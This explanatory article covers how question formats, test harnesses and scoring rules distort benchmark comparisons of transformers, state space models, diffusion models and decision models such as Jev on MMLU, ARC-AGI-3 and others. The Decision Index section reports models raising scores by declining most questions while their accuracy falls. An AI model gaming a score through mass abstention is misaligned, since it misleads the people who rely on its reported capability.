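This procedure can pick the wrong option in two ways. First, the gap between the bound and the true value differs from option to option. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the right answer has a true log-likelihood of −6.0 and a wrong one has −7.0, but the bound is loose by 1.5 for the right answer and by 0.2 for the wrong one. The harness then compares −7.5 with −7.2 and marks the model wrong, although the model gave the right answer a higher likelihood. Second, sampling adds noise, which can change which option scores higher when two are close.

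Both problems disappear when the answer is one token long, because there is only one pattern of hidden tokens and the bound becomes exact. LLaDA's results are consistent with a format penalty. On MMLU, where the answer is a single letter, it scored 65.9% against 65.4% for Llama 3 8B. On HellaSwag, where the harness compares whole sentence endings, it was several points behind. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with written solutions, it was far ahead. These results are weak evidence of a format penalty, however, because the two models had very different training data and LLaDA may simply be worse at everyday sentence endings.

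Later work has reduced the problem without removing it. *Block Diffusion* (Arriola and colleagues, 2025) describes models that write short blocks in order and use diffusion only within each block. Smaller blocks make the model more like an ordinary one and tighten the bound. *LLaDA 1.5* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced methods to reduce noise in the likelihood estimates, which had caused trouble in training on human preferences. When a table compares a transformer's exact perplexity with an upper bound for a diffusion model, the diffusion model is behind by at most the gap shown, and readers can't tell from the table how much of that gap is real.

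Scoring the answers a model generates avoids the likelihood problem, but the score can then depend on the generation settings. In LLaDA, the user sets the reply length and the number of refinement steps in advance, and either can change the answer.

### The Mamba study

The best-documented case of a question format understating a new architecture's ability comes from *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024). Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues trained models of about 8 billion parameters at NVIDIA: a transformer, pure state space models of the Mamba and Mamba-2 designs, and a hybrid. They used the same data and tokenizer throughout, which rules out the two most common confounders. They trained one set of models on 1.1 trillion tokens and a second set, without the original Mamba, on 3.5 trillion. The hybrid had 56 layers: 24 Mamba-2 layers, 4 attention layers, and 28 layers that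 process each token separately.

The pure state space models matched or beat the transformer on many common benchmarks but did much worse on MMLU. After training on 1.1 trillion tokens, and with five worked examples in the prompt, they scored nearly 15 points below the transformer and not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

Waleffe and colleagues then asked the same questions in two other formats. The standard version lists four lettered options and scores the probability of each letter. The second version asks for the letter followed by the text of the answer, and the transformer still scored higher. In the third, called cloze, the prompt contains only the question, and the harness ranks the full text of each possible answer as a continuation. The pure Mamba models scored slightly higher than the transformer in this format.

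The models therefore had about the same knowledge, but the lettered format kept the Mamba models' scores from reflecting it. The proposed explanation, which the study did not test directly, is that answering with a letter requires moving information from an option's text to its label. Attention makes this easy because the model can access the options directly when it answers. A model with a fixed-size state has to carry all four options and their labels forward in that state and keep them matched. Whatever the cause, the lettered version lacks measurement invariance, meaning that its scores do not reflect knowledge in the same way for both architectures.

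Standard MMLU requires a model to read a list and point to one item. Taking marks from a model that lacks this skill is fair if the score stands for general usefulness, but not if it stands for knowledge of law or chemistry, which is how people usually read MMLU. Mamba-2 was also able to learn the skill, and after 3.5 trillion tokens it was less than two points behind the transformer on the standard version. At 1.1 trillion tokens, the test had mostly measured how early each architecture learns the format.

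The pure state space models had another weakness that did not depend on format in this way. In the phonebook test, the prompt lists names and telephone numbers, gives two example lookups, and asks for one person's number. The transformer was almost perfect up to 4,096 tokens, the length it had trained on. The pure state space models began to fail at around 500 tokens, as expected with a fixed-size state. Their wrong answers often had several correct digits in the correct places, but exact-match scoring gives such answers zero. Partial credit would have raised their scores, even though a telephone number with a wrong digit is unusable.

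The hybrid had neither problem. After training on 3.5 trillion tokens, it beat the transformer on all 12 standard benchmarks, by 2.65 points on average, and it could do the phonebook lookup on inputs within its training length. Results from later hybrids confirm that a few attention layers are enough. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-H* (2025) reports accuracy equal to or better than similar-sized transformers such as Llama 3.1, at up to three times the speed. The lettered format is therefore a concern mainly for designs with no attention.

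### The order of a prompt

In a typical test prompt, the document comes first and the question last. A transformer can process the question and then retrieve the answer from the document, but a model with a fixed-size state has to select what to keep from the document before it processes the question.

*Just read twice* (Arora, Timalsina and colleagues, 2024) formalises the effect of order on memory using a computer science problem called set disjointness. A program reads two lists in sequence and must say whether they share any item. It has to store the first list to check the second against it, so it needs less memory when the shorter list comes first. Similarly, a model looking up one name in a phonebook of 1,000 entries needs to remember only that name if the question comes first, but up to 1,000 entries if the phonebook comes first, even though the task and the answer are the same.

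In one study, the simplest remedy was to repeat the prompt, so that the model had already processed the question when it read the prompt a second time. This raised scores by an average of 11.0 points across 16 recurrent models and six tasks that depend on information in the prompt. No weights changed, so the models already had the ability to score those 11 points, but a standard test harness would have missed it.

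Repeating the prompt takes relatively little extra computation in a recurrent model. Doubling the prompt's length doubles the model's computation, whereas full attention needs four times as many comparisons. On prompts of 32,000 tokens, the recurrent approach still processed text 11.9 times as fast as an efficient implementation of attention. *Just read twice* also proposes a recurrent design that reads the prompt in both directions before it answers. At 1.3 billion parameters, this design reached 96% of a transformer's average quality on the tasks.

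Repeating the prompt only for the new model would be unfair. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, found that repetition also helps ordinary commercial models when they answer without reasoning first. When the question comes after the document, a standard transformer can't use the question while processing the document, so it also benefits from a second reading. A fair comparison tests both models with the single and the repeated prompt and reports all four results.

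### Generation limits and answer extraction

When a model writes its answers, the harness sets a limit on how many tokens it may produce. Verma varied only this limit for Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K:

| Limit (tokens) | Answers cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.0% | 0.08% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

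The result for the 256-token limit is more worrying than the one for eight tokens. Nobody would use an eight-token limit for mathematics, but the 51.55% scored at 256 tokens looks like an ordinary result for a mediocre model. Raising the limit above 1,024 tokens made no difference. In a separate run, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 changed seven of the 1,319 final answers and corrected none of the wrong ones.

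The same token limit can leave enough room for one model's answers but not another's. Qwen3-8B's solutions averaged about 290 tokens. At roughly four bytes per token, a byte-level model that wrote the same solutions would need about 1,160 tokens on average, so a limit of 1,024 would cut off many of them. Reasoning can also use up the limit. With its reasoning mode on and a limit of 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B used every token on reasoning in every case, and its accuracy was 8.4%. Evaluators can show the problem with no extra work by reporting the share of answers that hit the limit.

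To score a model's response, a program has to find the final answer in the text. Verma scored one fixed set of Qwen3-8B's solutions with three extraction rules. Taking the last number in the text gave a score of 90.37%. Taking the number after the benchmark's final-answer marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule, which looked for phrases such as "answer is" or for an equals sign near the end, gave 54.59% because it often picked up an intermediate step.

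People write the rules for extracting a final answer from a model's response by looking at how existing models phrase their answers. A new model trained on other data may put the number first and the explanation after it, and then a rule that takes the last number in the response will mark correct answers wrong. Reading 50 of the new model's answers by hand takes an hour and would usually reveal this.

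### Models that write no text

Some models can't take tests that require written answers. TypeSafe AI released one such model, Jev, in September 2026. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) describes it as a new architecture, trained so that its stated probabilities match how often it is right. A program sends Jev text and questions, and receives a probability for every permitted answer. *What is Jev?* (Jevals, 2026) lists three kinds of question: a choice among up to 255 options, a position on an ordered scale, and yes or no. In one of its examples, a coding agent wants to run a command that would overwrite shared work. Jev gave a probability of 0.50 to asking the user first and 0.49 to blocking the command.

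Almeida, TypeSafe's founder, writes that Jev "*can't* hallucinate". This is true only in the sense that Jev cannot return an answer outside the list, but it can still choose a wrong answer from it with high confidence.

Most of today's capability indexes don't accommodate models that produce no text. The main Intelligence Index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, for example, includes coding and command-line tests, on which such a model could only score zero. Jev would get that score however well it routes customer complaints.

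The firm therefore runs a separate Decision Index. Artificial Analysis combines six tests in the current version. Reading documents such as receipts and résumés counts for 30% and the choice of when to use a software tool for 10%. The other four count for 15% each: judgements about workplace documents, factual knowledge, hard academic questions, and consistency when a question is reworded. On five of the six, each question scores

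$$50 \times \big(1 + c - (p - c)^2\big)$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave its chosen answer and $c$ is 1 if that answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 99.5 points and a wrong one earns 9.5. At 50% confidence the figures are 87.5 and 37.5. If a model's real chance of being right is $q$, its expected score is highest when it reports $p = q$, and then equals $50(1 + q^2)$. So honest confidence pays.

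The formula also gives about 50 to a model that declines every question and puts almost no probability on any real answer. A model that guesses among four options and claims 60% confidence averages 47. Declining can therefore raise a score while the number of right answers falls. Artificial Analysis' *SubQ Snap 1.3 scores 77 on the Decision Index v2.1* (2026) reports that the leading decision model raised its score on the hard academic questions by attempting 22% of them, down from 50%. Its accuracy fell from 9% to 2% over all of these questions, and by about half on the ones it attempted.

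A model can also score well on the consistency test by declining to answer. The test puts each question in several forms, with the options reordered or a yes-or-no question negated, and checks whether the model's answers are consistent. It directly tests for the kind of format sensitivity that distorted the MMLU results, and some models do badly on it. In the previous version of the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Clef was consistent across all forms of a question only 67% of the time. The leader, Mammoth 27B, scored 99%, largely because it consistently declined to answer.

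Language models can take the Decision Index too, since a harness can prompt them to pick from a list. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 77 on that version, against 73 for the best decision models, so the older design still led on a test built for the new one. But Haiku took 32.65 seconds per task, while Drex Max, one of the two decision models that scored 73, took 0.275 seconds and cost about a sixtieth as much. The quality gap lies in the document test, which gives credit only when all 15 answers about a document are right. Drex Max got 97% of individual answers right and passed 63% of documents, which is the rate independent errors would give ($0.97^{15} = 0.63$). Haiku got 99% of answers right and passed 92% of documents.

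Other scoring rules reverse that order. Benchmark Heaven's *Jev-class models* (2026) ranks systems by the geometric mean of their scores for intelligence, calibration, speed and cost. Jev came first in September with 75.4. GPT-5.6 Luna beat it on intelligence (97 to 90) and calibration (90 to 83) but came eleventh because its cost score was 28. Neither ranking is wrong, but a reader who sees only that Jev came first will probably assume it scored highest on intelligence.

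A lead on such a test is also weak evidence about architecture, because any language model can be made to return probabilities over a fixed list. *Jev와 유사한 오픈소스 결정 모델에 대한 정리* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, describes an unrelated index on which Jev scored 57.91 over 38 benchmarks. Gemma 4 31B, an ordinary language model changed only in how its answers are read out, scored 57.33. A transformer therefore seems able to match most of what distinguishes Jev on that index through the output format alone.

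Thresholds can distort these comparisons further. Husain and Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, warn against treating every probability above 0.50 as a yes without checking that this suits the task. If a model assigns faulty items a probability of fault of about 0.3 and sound items about 0.1, it separates the two perfectly, but a threshold of 0.50 misses every fault.

Comparing models by what happens after their answers are used can avoid the format problem. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026) describes a trial at Jack & Jill, a recruitment marketplace, in which Jev and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite each made shortlists from the same candidates for 150 jobs. Jev's lists kept 94.6% of the people whom hiring managers later asked to meet and Gemini's kept 93.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Jev's token costs were 88% lower. The figures come from TypeSafe and cover a single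 task, but they don't depend on how either model phrases an answer.

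## How the testing software limits what a model can remember

A model can answer an exam question from the prompt alone, but in a task with many steps it also needs to remember what it has already tried. Most language models store nothing between requests. The testing software, or harness, sends whatever record of earlier steps it has kept with each request, so the people who write the harness decide what the model can remember. In 2026, OpenAI and the ARC Prize Foundation disagreed about this issue in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

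### The games and their scoring

Each game has at least six levels. The player has up to seven actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell of the grid. The first level is a tutorial, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught, so a player who forgets a discovery has to use more actions to rediscover it. *ARC-AGI-3* counts only actions that affect the game, not reasoning or tool use.

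If a typical human needs $h$ moves for a level and the model needs $a$, the level's score is

$$S = \min\big(1.15,\ (h/a)^2\big)$$

The second level counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. A game's total can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In a six-level game the weights add up to 21, so a model that clears only the first three levels, in as many moves as a human, gets 6/21, or 29%. If it needs twice as many moves, it gets a quarter of that, or 7%, because the formula squares the ratio of human moves to model moves. A model that clears the same levels with 42% fewer moves triples its score, provided it stays below the cap.

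The human figures come from 458 members of the public, who had one attempt at each game they saw. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* says that $h$ was originally the second-best player's number of moves, but the foundation changed it to the median among players who finished the level because a single lucky run could set the original standard. A score of 100% is still not an average person's score, since the median leaves out the many people who never finished. In one of the public games, only 2 of 14 players succeeded. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48%.

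### What the official harness discarded

The official instructions to the model include the sentence "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn," so a model could write notes for later turns. But OpenAI's models do most of their reasoning in private text generated before the visible reply, and the harness deleted this text after every move. The model's input on later turns included its past moves and any short comments it had added, but not the plans behind those moves.

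The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A 64-by-64 frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the conversation could hold about 42 frames. Some levels take hundreds of moves, so the harness could drop the first frames of a level before the model finished it.

In May 2026 ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18% (*Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*). The review prompted OpenAI to examine its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 7.8% on the hidden games. OpenAI's staff noticed that the model spent a long time on each move, apparently working out the game from scratch every time.

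They then ran the public games with two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products. The first, retained reasoning, returns the model's earlier private reasoning to it with each new request. The second, compaction, replaces old messages with a summary when the conversation gets too long, instead of deleting them. On the same 25 games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it generated about a sixth as many output tokens. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

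These scores are for both settings together, so they don't show how much each contributed. OpenAI also ran the tests itself, on public games. The 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came from the hidden games, so the claim reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares scores from different sets. It isn't clear which set is harder. ARC Prize described the public games as materially easier in its technical report, but describes them as harder in its current testing policy. GPT-5.6 Sol's results under the official harness (13.3% public, 7.8% hidden) fit the earlier description better.

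François Chollet, the benchmark's creator, largely accepted OpenAI's point. The Decoder reports that he ruled out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but thought the difference was acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

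### The two scores of GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the foundation ran it on the hidden games under two conditions. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning state between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize published the results at each level of reasoning effort, including these four (costs rounded):

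| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The adapter runs scored higher and cost less at each of these levels. When the model solved a game under both harnesses at the same effort, it used 49% fewer tokens and was 3.66 times as fast with the adapter. Reasoning effort made a large difference under the Standard harness but almost none under the adapter. The foundation runs each test only once, so the difference between 98.6% and 99.9% is probably due to chance.

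TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that even with reasoning switched off, the model scored 96.7% with the adapter, 34 points more than it got under the Standard harness at maximum effort. A model that isn't reasoning presumably has little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain in that run probably came from better handling of the game's history, although outsiders can't inspect what the adapter carries over.

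The reported figures varied somewhat. OpenAI's draft announcement gave 98.6% and the live version 99.99%, and Chollet's post gave 66%, while the foundation's table has 62.7%. The popular comparison of GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which TNW also printed, was a more serious error because it mixes results from the two harnesses. Under the Standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra. That gain is still very large, so the discarded memory explains only part of Sol's poor result.

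In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Faisal, reporting the foundation's December results, specifies that the model achieved this score with a provider adapter. Claude Fable 5.2 led under the Standard harness, so which model is best at these games depends on the harness.

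### A harness that adds a procedure

Preserving a model's reasoning gives it nothing that it didn't produce itself. Schema, a harness first announced in July 2026, does much more. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, describe four operations that it offers the model:

1. The model writes a program that predicts the next frame from the current one and the chosen action.
2. The harness replays every recorded move through the program and lists the wrong predictions. In one game 138 of 139 moves matched, and the exception revealed that a certain object changes the colour of a key. The model added that rule, and all 139 matched.
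3. The harness searches inside the program for a sequence of moves that reaches a goal. For the same level it found a 15-move solution after examining 2,496 simulated positions.
4. The harness plays the moves one at a time and stops as soon as the real game differs from the prediction.

The third step fits the scoring rule very well because the 2,496 simulated positions don't count as moves. If a model had to try things out in the game itself, every attempt would count.

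With Schema, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% on the public games and completed each of them in fewer moves than the human baseline. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding software, the same model scored 58.7%. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 45.4% to 86.1%. (The original announcement, quoted on a discussion forum by westurner, had given 99% for "Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5".)

Zeng and colleagues also tested Opus 4.8 with parts of Schema removed, one at a time, on the ten games that take people the most moves. The full version scored 72.9%. The score fell to 59.2% without the planning search, 52.4% without the check during play, and 58.8% when the model had to describe the game in prose instead of code. The procedure is therefore responsible for a good part of the result. In one level, the model without the search had a program that correctly predicted all 252 recorded moves, but it worked out its route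 by hand and took 233 moves, compared with 65 for the full version.

All these scores come from the 25 public games, which anyone designing a harness can study. The foundation demonstrated the risk by releasing a harness that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* also lists a self-reported 100% for a system called Tycho. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, describes a similar result as saturation of the public set only, because the model was newer than the games and nobody had tried the system on hidden ones.

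There is some reason to think Schema would do well on hidden games. The models in its ARC-AGI-3 tests were trained on data from before the games' full public release, and the harness also helped on other benchmarks. On 21 text games with hidden rules, it raised GPT-6 Astra's wins from 11 to 19 at medium effort, though only from 19 to 21 at maximum effort. Systems built for ARC-AGI-3 can succeed on games their makers haven't seen. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the competition with 72.56% on the private set.

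### Preserving state, adding tools and adding task-specific help

GPT-5.6 Sol is the most useful model for telling these kinds of help apart, because it has taken the same 25 public games under four harnesses. OpenAI ran it under the first two, and Zeng and colleagues under the other two:

| Harness | What the model gets | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Official | Its visible replies and the recent frames | 13.3% |
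| OpenAI's | Its own reasoning, and summaries of older steps | 38.3% |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding software | Lasting notes, and the means to run code and commands | 62.3% |
| Schema | A program workspace with checking, search and verified play | 96.7% |

Two teams produced these numbers with different prompts and software, so the size of each gain is approximate. Preserving state seems to add about 25 points, general tools about another 25, and Schema's procedure another 34.

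Retained reasoning is the easiest of these to justify counting as part of the model, because it contains no hint about the game and no skill that the model lacks. Compaction is a little harder to justify, since somebody designed the summarising step and a good summary is useful work. But it is as general as retained reasoning, and OpenAI trained the model to work with both.

A model that can write and run a search program doesn't have to do the search itself. Tests of what AI agents can accomplish at work should include tools, because working agents have them. But tools are a problem when only one of the models being compared has them. Strands Agents, which makes harnesses, contrasts the 99.95% that Claude Opus 5 scored in a Strands harness with the official score of 30.16%. The two tests differed in tools and memory, and almost certainly in the games as well, since outsiders can't run the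 hidden set. It's therefore impossible to tell from the two scores how much each difference contributed.

The most extreme kind of help works only on the test. The replay harness, for example, needs no intelligence. The Duke University harness greatly improved a model's result on one game but didn't help it on another, which shows how narrowly such help can apply. Schema is hard to classify. It has the model follow the ordinary scientific procedure of stating a theory, checking it against all the evidence and using it to plan. That procedure is useful beyond ARC-AGI-3, but people supplied it. A score of 96.7% shows that GPT-5.6 Sol can carry out the procedure, but not that the model would have come up with it.

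### Whether to use one harness for every model

The foundation favours a common harness on the grounds that a general intelligence shouldn't need outside help with an unfamiliar task. A minimal interface also shows what a model does when nobody has adjusted the test setup to help it. If each company brings its own adapter, part of the score measures that company's software, which outsiders can't inspect. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that a model might even use tools behind its provider's interface without the tester knowing.

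A model can still succeed with the Standard harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, partly by inventing a compact shorthand for recording each game's rules. Keeping good notes is a real skill, so a test that rewards it still has some value.

But identical software doesn't guarantee equal conditions. If one model keeps its plans in its visible replies and another in private reasoning, a rule that deletes private reasoning hurts the second model much more. There was also a complaint that the foundation had used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. If so, the conditions weren't identical to begin with.

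The comparison with people is even weaker, because the human players who set the baseline could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. A model that keeps its reasoning is therefore closer to their situation than one that loses it after every move. The foundation says that human and AI players received the same information, which is true as far as the instructions go.

On balance, OpenAI's objection is right for retained reasoning and compaction. A harness that removes a mechanism the model was trained to use tests a different system, one that no customer has to use. The score is useful for measuring how well the model performs without that mechanism, but it is a poor estimate of what the model can do, and for a safety test it would be an underestimate. The objection doesn't apply to Schema, because no model discussed here was trained to depend on it.

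### Models that keep their memory in an internal state

Every model in this dispute writes its reasoning as text, or at least as tokens that a provider can store and send back. Some newer designs instead keep their memory in lists of numbers. No one seems to have published a test of such a model under both kinds of harness, so what follows is inference from how the designs work.

A state space model's state is determined by the tokens the model has read, so the effect depends on what the harness deletes. If the harness discards the state after each move but resends the full text, including the reasoning, the model rebuilds the same state and only computing time is lost. If the harness leaves out older text, the rebuilt state lacks whatever that text contributed.

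The size of the loss depends on how fast the state fades. In the simplest case, where the state shrinks by a factor $A$ at each token, the part that comes from everything before the last $n$ tokens is

$$A^{n}\, h_{t-n}$$

With $A = 0.9999$ and a window of 175,000 tokens, this factor is about 0.00000003, so the model had already forgotten the deleted text. With $A = 0.99999$ it is 0.17, so truncation removes text the model could still have used. Truncation would therefore do the most harm to models with the longest memory. It would also be unnecessary for them, because a fixed-size state doesn't grow as the game goes on.

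A small looping model could be worse off than GPT-6 Astra. The Standard harness compensates for lost reasoning by letting the model write notes, and GPT-6 Astra used them well. A model that outputs only a move or a grid can't write notes. If its developers had trained it to carry its internal state from one move to the next, a harness that passes only text would remove its entire working memory. The loss could well be larger than the 37-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's best results, but nobody has measured it.

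An adapter that saves the model's state after each move and restores it before the next would fix this. But a young company with a new architecture may have trouble getting one into an official test. The foundation's policy restricts commercial tests to interfaces that bring in more than $10 million a month, so the company would probably have to release its system as open source and hope the foundation selects it for verification.

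Such an adapter would also need a rule for when to clear the state. Human players met each game only once, but they remembered the games they had played earlier in the session. A language model normally starts each game with an empty conversation. If a tester forgot to clear a recurrent model's state between games, the model could carry over what it had learned, and its score would be too high for a fair comparison with models that start afresh.

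## Differences that common benchmarks and small trials do not show

An average score can hide a large difference between two designs, even when the question format is suitable and the harness deletes nothing. *Cross-Platform Evaluation of Reasoning Capabilities in Foundation Models* (de Curtò, de Zarzà and colleagues, 2025) compared Falcon-Mamba, a state space model, with Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer, on 19 problems from subjects such as physics and economics. Falcon-Mamba scored 0.590 and Llama 0.576. The same Llama model had scored 0.593 on other hardware, so the two were effectively tied. But these designs differ most in their ability to find one detail in a long text, which short academic problems rarely require.

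### Copying and recall

Suppose a model reads $n$ random tokens from a vocabulary of $V$ and then has to repeat them. There are $V^n$ possible texts. A model with a fixed-size state can use only that state when it writes its answer, so it needs a different state for every text. A state of $b$ bits has $2^b$ possible values, which means that

$$b \ge n \log_2 V$$

Storing a random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 15.6 bits, so a fixed state of 1,000 32-bit numbers can hold at most about 2,050 such tokens, however the model is trained. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model whose state is more than one bit too small to hold random texts of a given length will miscopy over half of them. A transformer avoids this problem because its memory grows with the text.

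Modern recurrent models have much larger states than this, which should be large enough by the counting argument alone. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer whose state has about 553,000 numbers of 16 bits each, enough in principle for more than 560,000 random tokens. In practice, models use the space much less efficiently. The layer divides its state among 30 separate memories with keys of 96 dimensions, so each memory can hold only 96 entries without interference.

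To test how soon such models fail, Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters to copy strings of random letters. For strings of up to 300 letters, the transformers learned the task from about a hundredth as many examples as the Mamba models. In a second experiment, the models were trained on strings of up to 50 letters until they made no mistakes, then tested on longer ones. Mamba's accuracy dropped to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded 50 letters, while a transformer with a position encoding designed for the task copied strings of 1,000 letters almost perfectly.

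The transformer seems to copy by lookup. It takes the last few tokens it wrote, finds the same sequence in the input, and writes whatever came next there. This method should fail when a sequence occurs twice with different continuations. When Jelassi and colleagues inserted repeated sequences into the input, accuracy stayed steady for repeats of up to four tokens and fell for longer ones.

Those models were trained only on copying, but ordinary language models show the same difference. Jelassi and colleagues compared Mamba models with Pythia transformers of similar sizes, trained on the same dataset with the same tokenizer. The Mamba models generally had slightly lower perplexity, so a choice based on perplexity would have favored them. But the smallest transformer, with 410 million parameters, copied passages better than the largest Mamba model, with 2.8 billion. It was also better at finding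 a phone number in a list of 70 or more entries, and the NVIDIA study of Mamba later confirmed Mamba's weakness at this task. When the researchers shuffled the words of the passages, the largest Mamba model could not copy any passage of 300 tokens. Natural text is partly predictable, so a model can store it in fewer bits than shuffled text.

Mamba could search the text but had trouble storing it. When the sequence to look up came before the text, the fixed-state models found the answer perfectly, even in texts longer than any they had trained on.

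Perplexity can conceal a recall problem because few tokens depend on recall. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) compared 17 models with five architectures, several of which replaced attention with gated convolutions. These combine earlier tokens using learned weights that depend on how far back a token is, not on what it is. The researchers identified tokens that a model could predict by looking back, such as "Rice" after a later "Tim" in a text that has already mentioned "Tim Rice". Counting only word pairs that were fairly rare in training, these tokens made up 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the average gap in quality between the gated convolutions and attention.

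The perplexities of two of the smaller models show how this works:

| | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, 125 million parameters | 11.01 | 2.16 | 12.45 |
| Hyena (gated convolution), 158 million | 11.60 | 5.00 | 12.28 |

Hyena was slightly better than attention on the other tokens but much worse on the recall tokens, where its loss was 0.84 nats higher per token. Recall tokens were 6.4% of the total, so this added 0.064 × 0.84, or 0.054 nats, to its average loss. The total gap between the models was 0.052 nats. If Hyena had been about 0.06 nats better than attention on the other tokens, the two models would have had the same perplexity, and the average would have hidden the recall problem.

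Making the model larger didn't help much. A transformer with 70 million parameters had a perplexity of 2.41 on the recall tokens, while a Hyena model twenty times its size had 3.43. Repeated word pairs are only a rough indicator of recall, and the share of the gap they accounted for ranged from 66% to 100% among the gated designs in the main results. Still, a difference this large is hard to explain as an artefact of the method.

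Adding a small amount of attention closes most of the gap. In *Zoology*, hybrids that used attention only at selected positions closed 97.4% of it. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that the recurrent layers in a hybrid also contribute to recall by constructing the query that the attention layers use for the lookup.

### State tracking

Some recurrent designs have the advantage in state tracking, which means following a series of changes and reporting the result. In the shell game, for example, a player watches someone move cups around and then has to say which one hides the ball. The order of the moves matters. If the ball starts in position 1, swapping positions 1 and 2 and then positions 2 and 3 moves it to position 3. Making the same swaps in the opposite order moves it to position 2.

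A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all the tokens in parallel, so it can handle a long series of dependent steps only if some shortcut condenses them into a few parallel ones. Tracking a light switch has such a shortcut, because a light that starts off is on whenever the number of flips is odd. Computer scientists believe that no shortcut works at every length for tracking arbitrary rearrangements of five objects. The limits on transformers described here depend on a widely held conjecture about circuits of fixed depth, TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, which states this belief formally.

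*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) proved that S4 and Mamba, two well-known state space models, have much the same limit as transformers, although they are recurrent models, which update their state at every token and so look well suited to the shell game. In Mamba, the matrix $A$ that updates the old state at each token is diagonal, so it multiplies each number in the state by its own factor. The product of these factors is the same in any order. This makes the combined effect of many updates easy to compute in parallel, but it also prevents the matrices from representing a sequence of swaps.

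The same study trained models to track rearrangements of five objects and recorded how many layers each needed for 90% accuracy. One layer was enough at every length tested for both an older kind of recurrent network and a state space model modified to use a full matrix that depends on the current token. The transformer, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences got longer, although S4 and Mamba often needed fewer than the transformer.

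Newer recurrent designs use matrices that can represent swaps. The recurrent layers in Olmo Hybrid are a version of Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention, with the update

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}\,(I - 2\beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}) + v_t k_t^{\top}$$

where $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ lie between 0 and 1. If both are close to 1 and the key is $k_t = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, the state is multiplied by nearly

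$$I - 2k_t k_t^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which swaps two parts of it. The original Gated DeltaNet lacks the factor of 2. With the same key, its matrix has ½ in every position, so it replaces both parts with their average and loses track of which was which.

Merrill, Li and colleagues tested the designs on short computer programs. In one task, a program repeatedly swapped the values of five variables, and the model had to give one of the final values. The recurrent model and the hybrid were nearly perfect at every length, while the transformer's accuracy fell quickly as the number of swaps grew. Without the factor of 2, the recurrent model's accuracy on 128 swaps fell to 22%, about the same as guessing among five values. In another task, the model had to look up one entry in a list of bits. The transformer and the hybrid did well, but the recurrent model was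 right only 68% of the time with 128 bits, where guessing would give 50%. A third task required both skills, and only the hybrid stayed essentially perfect.

Three prominent hybrids, Qwen3-Next, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear, don't use this version of the update, according to the same paper. They probably lack its advantage in state tracking, so a model doesn't necessarily have that advantage just because it is a hybrid.

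Common benchmarks seldom reveal these differences, partly because they let models write out their reasoning. As *M²RNN* (2026) notes, the theoretical limit applies to transformers that answer without intermediate steps. A transformer that writes down the ball's position after every swap only has to work out one swap at a time. The difference between the designs then appears as extra tokens rather than wrong answers.

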